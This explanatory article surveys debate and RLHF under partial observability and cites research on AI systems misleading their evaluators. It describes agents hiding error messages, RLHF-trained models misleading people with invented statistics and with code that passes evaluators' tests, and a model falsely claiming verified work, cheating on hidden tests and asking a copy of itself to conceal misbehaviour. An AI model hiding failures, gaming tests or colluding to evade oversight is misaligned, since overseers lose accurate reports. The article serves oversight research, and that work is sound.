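# Debate as a remedy when human evaluators cannot observe what an AI system did

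## What evaluators cannot see, and why debate was proposed

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer or action is right, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model, decides which of them earns a reward. Training such systems usually relies on ratings from evaluators, who often see only part of what a system did, so the system can learn to appear successful even when it has failed.

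In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments of short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that the evaluators could not tell the difference because they were looking at flat images of a three-dimensional scene. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

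### How ratings become a reward

Nobody programmed the hand to fool anyone. The behaviour came out of the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning a system tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and shifts towards whatever earns more. For a board game a programmer can write the reward down as a rule. For a backflip, or a helpful answer, that is much harder, so RLHF infers the reward from human choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did it this way:

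1. The system acts in its environment, and an evaluator watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the evaluator's choices. It gives every moment of behaviour a number, and the numbers in a clip add up to the clip's score.
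3. The system trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The link between scores and choices is a formula. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the total scores of two clips, the model predicts that the evaluator will prefer *A* with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

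If two clips have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, so if evaluators choose one kind of clip over another 88% of the time, the reward model learns to score them about two points apart. If a clip of a real grasp looks the same as a clip of a hand that merely blocks the view, evaluators will split evenly between them and the reward model will score them the same. The system then gets no more reward for grasping than for blocking the view, and will drift towards whichever behaviour is easier to learn.

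Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator's response was random. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but the evaluators of the robot hand were wrong in a consistent direction, so more comparisons of the same footage would have reinforced the error. The reward model also spreads an error far beyond the clips in which it arose. Evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environments. For the backflip, one person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, which guided about 70 hours of simulated experience.

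Developers train language models by the same three steps, using passages of text instead of video clips. The evaluator can be a human or another language model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that training for tasks without an automatic test of correctness, such as creative writing or designing experiments, relies heavily on labels from human experts, ratings from other language models, or both.

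### Three reasons why evaluators miss a failure

The robot hand went wrong because the evaluator could not see a relevant fact. This is called partial observability, meaning that the evaluator sees only some of the facts that determine how good the behaviour was. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically and gives everyday examples. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the system consulted, and a software assistant does much of its work in the background.

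In other cases, more access would not help, because evaluators can already see everything and the work is too difficult for them to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check machine-written summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

Evaluators also have limited time. The log of a long software task can run to thousands of lines, and companies often pay evaluators per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. If an evaluator stops reading before an error message on line 3,140, the effect is the same as if the message were missing from the log. Casper and colleagues therefore say that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability.

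These causes call for different remedies. Casper and colleagues class missing information and carelessness as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them. They class excessive difficulty as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The white lines around the robot hand support this classification, because OpenAI could add them as depth cues once it knew that evaluators lacked depth information. But classing missing information as tractable looks optimistic for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers. A developer who does not know which fact is missing has to show the evaluator everything, and the evaluator then lacks the time to review it all.

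### What the 2018 proposal was for

Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes their aim as designing training protocols that use the growing power of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly for tasks "too complicated for a human to directly judge".

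Irving and colleagues argued for debate by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can imitate them. Other tasks, like the backflip, are ones people cannot perform but can recognise when done well, and for these RLHF is enough. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for a person to spot, so one might train a system to point them out. But a claimed flaw may itself be mistaken, and somebody has to point that out too, and so on. The natural limit of this series is two systems that criticise each other until the dispute comes down to something a person can decide. The argument depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported this hope with results from complexity theory, and said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

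The proposal does allow for facts the judge cannot see, but only in limited ways. A question may come with more material than a person can take in, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, and the debaters may reveal small parts of it to the judge. Irving and colleagues require that the revealed part be impossible to fake. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers it.

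Hiding information from the judge also let researchers imitate debaters who reason better than the judge. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything one could debate, so the experimenters proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, and they did this in their own small image experiment. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, describes the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale.

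In the image experiment, both debaters saw the whole picture, and the rules guaranteed that every revealed pixel was genuine. These conditions may not hold when an AI agent conceals a failure. If the agent suppressed an error message, the message may no longer exist, or the rival system may never have had access to it. Even a rival that knows about the error may be unable to prove it. Using debate to uncover hidden facts therefore extends the 2018 idea, and it needs its own argument about what the rival can access, what it can prove, and what incentives the debaters have.

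### One debate from start to finish

The following example is adapted from Lang and colleagues, who use it to study ratings and do not propose debate. A user asks an AI agent to install a graphics card driver and CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The driver installs properly, but CUDA fails. The agent ran the CUDA installer with a suffix that makes the operating system discard error messages, so the user's log shows a successful driver installation and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent reports that both are installed.

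Under plain RLHF, the user reads a confident report and a clean log, and may well approve. If they do, the agent gets rewarded, and training makes it more likely to repeat the trick.

Debate adds a second debater, the critic, which is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output. Suppose the critic can read the full command history but the judge cannot.

| Party | What it sees | What earns it a reward |
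|---|---|---|
| Agent (first debater) | Its own actions, the report, the critic's statements | A verdict that CUDA works |
| Critic (second debater) | The command history, the report, the agent's statements | A verdict that CUDA does not work |
| Judge | The report, the short log, both sides' statements, and any lines they quote from the history | Nothing in the basic game; the method depends on the judge trying to be right |

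The agent first claims that both installations succeeded. The critic disputes this and quotes the line of the history in which the agent ran the installer with error messages switched off. Software checks the quotation against the stored history and marks it as genuine, so the judge need not take the critic's word for it. The agent replies that it switched off the messages to keep the log short, which is a common and innocent practice. The critic then quotes a later line, in which the agent tried to start the CUDA compiler and the computer could not find it. The agent answers that the compiler is in a folder that the computer does not search by default. That could be true, so the critic quotes a listing of that folder, made after the installation, which shows it was empty. The agent has no further reply, and the judge finds for the critic.

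The judge never read the whole history and may know little about CUDA. The exchange narrowed the question from whether the installation worked to whether one folder was empty. This was possible only because the history was intact, the critic could read it, and the judge could trust the quotations.

Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Experimenters have also used graded scores. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge gave a probability for each side, and each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability on its side. A debater whose answer the judge rates at 90% scores about −0.15, while the opponent, at 10%, scores about −3.3. The human judges were also scored, by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge's score is highest on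 average when the judge reports honest beliefs.

In training, the debate's verdict replaces the user's rating. If an agent regularly loses debates when it conceals failures, it does better by reporting them. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as it does with ratings. An agent that acts step by step needs one debate for each action, because each action depends on the one before. After training, the developer can run the agent without debate.

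Debate formats differ in whether the critic must object. The critic in the table earns a reward only when the judge finds a failure, so it has an incentive to attack successful installations too. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, including the same one, so neither has to lie. Elasky and colleagues likewise let the critic agree or disagree with the answer it is given. Many experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, which guarantees a dispute on every question.

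### Consultancy, and two kinds of experiment

Researchers test what the second debater contributes by removing it. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison, which they call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may question the expert before deciding. In the installation example, the judge might ask why the log contains nothing about CUDA. The agent could reply that the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and there would be no second debater to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use already has this structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

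In the original version, the researchers assign the consultant its answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which evaluators cannot tell true from false and the system exploits it. A real system may be right far more often than that, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this version is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. They also test open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a judge who answers without help. Whether debate "works" depends a good deal on which of these it is compared with.

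It depends as much on what separates the judge from the debaters. In a hidden-information setting, the debaters can consult material that the judge cannot see. For instance, Michael and colleagues asked judges about the plot of a short story that only the debaters could read. The judges saw only the arguments and short certified quotations. In a shared-information setting, everyone has the same material but the judge is less able, as when a weaker model has to decide whether a stronger model's program is correct. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) acknowledges that access to information is only one way future models may surpass their supervisors. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally also cover gaps in reasoning and knowledge, since theory predicts benefits from debate that a test of hidden text cannot fully measure.

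The hidden-information experiments are the closer match for a concealed software failure, although the distinction between hidden and shared information depends on the time available. A judge who receives the entire command history nominally shares the debaters' information, but with ten minutes to read thousands of lines, the judge will still depend on what the debaters choose to quote. Conversely, a long enough debate can reveal hidden information. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, debaters with unlimited rounds could have revealed the whole story piece by piece, so the researchers deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score each time the judge asked for another round.

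## A mathematical model of feedback from partial observations

In the installation example, the agent benefits from hiding a failure only if the user rates a log that shows no error above one that does. That depends on how the user explains the missing error. A user who assumes that the agent never tried to install CUDA will rate the log higher than one who suspects that the agent hid a failure. Lang and colleagues include this suspicion in their mathematical model of RLHF, which lets them calculate when hiding a failure benefits the agent.

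### How beliefs enter the reward

The model treats an agent's work as a sequence of states, such as "driver installed" followed by "CUDA installation failed". Each state has a reward, which represents how much the evaluator would value that state if they knew about it. The rewards along a sequence *s* add up to its return, *G(s)*. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Installations succeed or fail partly by chance, so one policy can produce different sequences. Training should maximise *J*, the policy's average return.

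The evaluator sees only an observation *O(s)*, which in this case is the log, and different sequences can leave the same log. After reading it, the evaluator gives each possible sequence *s′* a probability, *B(s′ | O(s))*. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator values the log at the average return of the sequences that could lie behind it, weighted by these probabilities:

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

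*G* is what a sequence is worth, and *G_obs* is what it appears to be worth. *J_obs* is the average of *G_obs* over the sequences a policy produces, and it measures how good the policy looks.

When the evaluator compares two logs, their choices follow the usual RLHF formula, but with these estimates in place of the true scores. Ordinary RLHF then infers scores from these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers *G_obs* (plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best), and the agent trains to maximise *J_obs* instead of *J*.

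### The CUDA installation in numbers

In the CUDA example, installing the driver is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth a further 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, and the user subtracts an extra penalty *r* if the agent hid the failure. When the log shows a working driver and nothing about CUDA, the agent either hid a failed installation or stopped after the driver. The user's suspicion, *p_H*, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure in this case. With *r* = 1 and *p_H* = 0.5, the outcomes compare as follows.

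| Outcome | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Driver success only | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stops after the driver | Driver success only | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows share an apparent value because they share a log, and −2 is halfway between −5 and 1.

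Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that logs errors earns a reward of 11 or −4 with equal chance, so its actual and apparent averages are both 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns 11 or −5, which averages 3.0, but it appears to earn 11 or −2, which averages 4.5. Ordinary RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors.

Both policies leave the same log when CUDA works, so they differ only when it fails. The user values a logged error at −4 and a silent log at 1 − *p_H*(5 + *r*), where *p_H* is the user's probability that silence means a hidden failure. Hiding errors scores better whenever *p_H* is below 5/(5 + *r*). At *r* = 1, *p_H* must exceed 5/6, or about 83%, before honest logging becomes the better strategy. The threshold is lower for a user who minds concealment more, and at *r* = 5 it is one half.

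Lang and colleagues ran RLHF with a simulated evaluator over a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agent switched strategies exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the calculation, but it isn't evidence about how real users read a log, because the simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure an evaluator's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero if it does not:

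$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{obs}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{obs}(s))$$

A hidden CUDA failure looks worth −2 but is worth −5, so the overestimation error is 3. The failure happens half the time, so the hiding policy's average overestimation error is 1.5, which is the full difference between its apparent value of 4.5 and its true value of 3.0.

They then define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

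- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better (higher *J_obs*).
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and it is worse (lower *J*).

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less intuitive, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next, but instead describes the work in such detail that no time is left. The supervisor learns more about last week's work, but the project suffers.

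In their software example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as not trying. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which shows that the installation succeeded but produces a long log that the user would rather not see. For the NumPy step alone, the rewards behind their formulas are 5 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for skipping it. Suppose the installation works half the time and a verbose log reduces the reward for a success by 1. The default installation is then truly best, with an average reward of 2, while the verbose one averages 1.5.

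If the user thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, the default installation looks worth −0.25 and the verbose one looks worth 1.5. The agent learns to be verbose, which gives the user proof they did not want and, on average, half a point less than the default installation would. If the user instead thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, skipping NumPy looks worth 4.5, more than any attempt to install it, so the agent learns to skip it. The agent switches from verbose installation to skipping when the user's estimate passes 30%. The default installation never looks best, because skipping the step leaves the same log as a successful default installation without risking a visible error.

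A user's suspicion can also lead to a worse choice in the CUDA example. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But to a user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. Ordinary RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the user can see that the agent isn't hiding anything.

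These examples illustrate a general result, Theorem 4.5. If each state always produces the same observation, then a policy that is optimal for *J_obs* but not for *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal for *J* but not for *J_obs*.

The proof is short. For every sequence, overestimation error minus underestimation error equals apparent value minus true value. Averaged over everything a policy π does, this becomes

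$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{obs}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

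The theorem classifies what goes wrong when RLHF picks a bad policy, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much value is lost. An action can also look better than it is and still be the best one available, as in one of the appendix examples.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The choice formula assumes that people are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they usually pick the option they value more and make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave this way. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

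The CUDA result would hold under a much weaker assumption. Honest logging and hiding differ only after a failure, so any evaluator who consistently prefers the silent log to the log with an error will reward hiding, whatever formula describes their mistakes. An appendix example shows more generally that RLHF can miss the best action whichever observation the evaluator prefers. An agent has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, of which *c* is best. The outcomes of *b* and *c* look the same, so RLHF has to give them the same score, but *c* occasionally ends in the outcome of *a*. If the shared score is higher than the score for *a*, the agent picks *b*, which always gets that score. If it is lower, the agent picks *a*.

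The model's assumption about the evaluator's beliefs is harder to defend. In the CUDA example, the user only has to choose between two explanations for a log that shows no errors. After a long software task, the model would require the evaluator to assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues accept that people do not think this way and instead form beliefs about a few relevant features.

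The model also keeps the evaluator's beliefs fixed while the agent's policy changes. In the worked example, an agent that always hides errors leaves a silent log only when CUDA has failed, but the user still assumes a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. A user who knew the policy would value a silent log at −5 and hiding at its true 3.0, and would therefore prefer honest logging, at 3.5. An appendix to the paper proves that, in general, *J_obs* equals *J* if the evaluator knows the exact policy, understands how the environment works and updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and point out that such an evaluator could work out a policy's value without any observations. Real evaluators probably fall between fixed beliefs and full knowledge of the policy, since they may grow suspicious after catching an agent once without knowing what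 it does in general.

Observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent cannot influence the evaluator by telling them what happened. Lang and colleagues make this simplification deliberately, but it matters especially for debate, because the agent's confident report that CUDA works and any reply from a critic would have to be added to the model.

### When withholding information helps the user

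Partial observability does not by itself give an agent a reason to hide errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies an assistant that shares the user's goals but does not know at the start what they are. In its version of the CUDA example, logging is off by default and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation has succeeded and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. Its payoff depends on the user making the right decision, whereas the payoff of an agent trained with RLHF depends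 on the user's approval.

Even so, an assistant of this kind sometimes does best by withholding information. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but told the user more. Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant can only remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible versions so that any version the user picks will work.

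Each removal, taken alone, destroys information about what is available. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, provided the user also acts optimally. They call the behaviour interference rather than deception because a user who knows the policy can also form accurate probabilities about what happened. If the assistant can send messages freely, it need not remove anything, because it can tell the user which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues add that in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

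An assistant may also interfere with what the user observes for two other reasons. It may show the user a false choice to learn their preferences, for example by presenting two similar computers as different types and watching which one the user picks. It may also simplify information for a user who makes mistakes. In one example, one of two command options is better by either 1 point or 7 points. A full manual page shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better, so the user expects an average advantage of 4 points.

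With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, a Boltzmann-rational user averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary scores higher because such a user often gets a 1-point choice wrong but rarely gets a 4-point choice wrong. The formula ignores the effort of reading a long page, which is the intuitive reason to prefer a summary. This argument for withholding information therefore relies on the Boltzmann assumption far more than the CUDA result does.

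These cases complicate a critic's job. A critic rewarded for every omission it exposed would object to the helpful list of CUDA versions as well as the hidden error, and the judge would have to work out whether each omission had harmed the user.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If RLHF fails because it ignores what the evaluator believes, one remedy is to account for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. When an evaluator approves a log that shows no errors because they think the installation worked, the learner should infer that they value a working installation, not an error-free log.

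Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner could discover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Their Theorem 5.2 states that the choices are compatible with the true return *G* and with any alternative of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where *c* is a constant and *G′* is a change in the returns that meets two conditions. It must come from changing the rewards of individual states, and it must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If the only such change is zero, the choices reveal the true return up to a constant.

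The CUDA example contains ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the user considers both equally likely, their choices depend only on the average of the two rewards. Both true rewards are 10, but rewards of 110 with error messages off and −90 with them on would produce the same choices. An agent trained on the second pair would switch off error messages every time. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because comparisons between other logs determine the value of stopping early, and the value of a silent success then follows from the user's known beliefs.

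Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on both examples. They gave the learner a simulated evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, and used a penalty of 1 in each setting.

| Task and chance of success | User's reading of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | RLHF with known beliefs learns to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
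| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, and log errors | Stop after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Skip NumPy | Install with default logging | Install with default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Install with verbose logging | Install with default logging | Install with default logging |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. The theory explains the successes in the two NumPy settings, where the choices determine the true return. In both CUDA settings, the choices leave the true return ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The correction failed in the other, which is worked through above, and the agent still learned to hide its errors.

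In practice nobody would know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but their proof applies only when there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, a return that fits the evaluator's choices can be unsafe to train on. In one appendix example, some of these returns lead to policies even worse than those of ordinary RLHF.

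*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features. In one example, an evaluator rates computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability, but notices none. The ratings then contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, so a reward function that rewards the system for producing them fits the ratings as well as the true one.

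Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. The evaluator believes this piece differs from the one with the missed vulnerability only in being insecure, so the difference between their ratings shows how much a vulnerability lowers a rating. The learner can then apply that reduction to all insecure code, including the piece the evaluator misjudged. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the evaluator's feedback determines the true return in this way.

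The example requires the learner to have information about both the features the code has and the features the evaluator believes it has. For the CUDA agent, the learner would need a way to detect hidden failures, and a developer who had one could show the user the result. Belief modelling therefore helps most when a machine can detect a fact but has not learned how much people care about it.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs precisely. A broader model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, the learner still infers the correct return. However, a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI systems, because they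 hypothesize that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of those representations. Their paper is theoretical and presents this as a preliminary proposal.

Lang and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid modelling beliefs. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on full observations. Evaluators could also question the policy about the facts that matter to them, but getting an AI system to report what it knows is an unsolved problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. A user could ask the CUDA agent whether it had suppressed any errors, but an agent that had suppressed them could give a false answer. Debate would give a second system a reason to contradict that answer, but the paper's main text does not propose it.

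## Observed cases of AI systems misleading their evaluators

The CUDA agent learned to hide errors from a simulated user whose beliefs the researchers had written down in advance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF similarly teaches language models to mislead real people. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models they had instructed to deceive or trained on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues instead used ordinary training methods and asked people to assess the models' work before and after training.

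### How RLHF changed what people approved

In the reading task, the model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. The evaluators saw all of this and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem, and the evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

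Wen and colleagues could check these verdicts against a better standard. People working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

The models had 7 billion parameters each, which is small by today's standards. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version on a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This approximated the behavior of evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

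The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to assess answers to 250 questions per task. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
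| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, approval rose while the models' true correctness barely changed, a pattern Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, wrongly approved programs would account for the entire rise in approval in the programming case. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its reading answers less accurately than chance.

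Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, up from 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the result wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

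### Evaluators with access but too little time

These evaluators had the evidence in front of them, so a critic would have had plenty to point to. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators lacked time, and perhaps skill, whereas the user in the CUDA example lacked access to the error message.

The programs are the clearest case. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests and the one written before RLHF passed 58.3%, but only the later one passed every test the evaluator tried. A critic would have needed to supply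 only one input on which the program failed, and the evaluator could have run it within the ten minutes allowed.

On the reading task, the trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and one evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. A critic could point out that the figures do not appear in the passage, and a text search would confirm it. If the model quoted selectively, the critic could quote what it left out. But some arguments contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect that no single quotation refutes, so the judge has to follow the reasoning.

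Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors without a critic, using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that emerges from ordinary training.

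The study covers two tasks, and its evaluators judge only whether an output is right or wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more capable evaluators, or more detailed feedback, might give different results. Evidence about current agents comes mainly from developers. With each major model, they publish a "system card" that describes how they tested the model and what they found.

### Agents that misreport their work

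OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case much like the CUDA example. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, while an automated monitor reviewed its work. The model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not, according to the monitor's summary. After someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it from the integral.

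A reader of the draft would have seen the claim but not the script. OpenAI's researchers could presumably have opened the script, so they lacked either time or a reason to look. A critic could have quoted the line that assigned the answer. The judge would then have needed to recognise only that the script copied the result instead of calculating it, which is much easier than checking the integral.

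OpenAI reports that such behaviour is rare and usually minor, such as the model overstating its confidence or success. From simulations of ChatGPT use, OpenAI predicted that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In simulations of coding work inside the company, however, the model took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

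The same system card shows why a critic needs the agent's final report as well as the record behind it. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When tools failed or a coding task was impossible, the model often acknowledged the problem in its reasoning and planned to be open about it. But the final answer, which the monitors did not see, could still present unverified work as complete.

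METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it obtained source code that revealed the expected answer.

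A scorer that looked only at the final submission would have counted these runs as successes, which would put the time horizon above 270 hours. Counting them as failures gives about 11.3 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

METR describes the model's bad behaviour as fairly overt, so a critic with the full record could have quoted the steps that revealed it. The judge would still have needed to decide whether the task's rules forbade those steps. That can be disputed, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, and METR believes the exact wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

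OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is a particular concern for debate because the critic may well be a copy of the agent. Opposed rewards are supposed to stop the two from cooperating, but these incidents did not test whether they do.

### Omitted actions and invented obstacles

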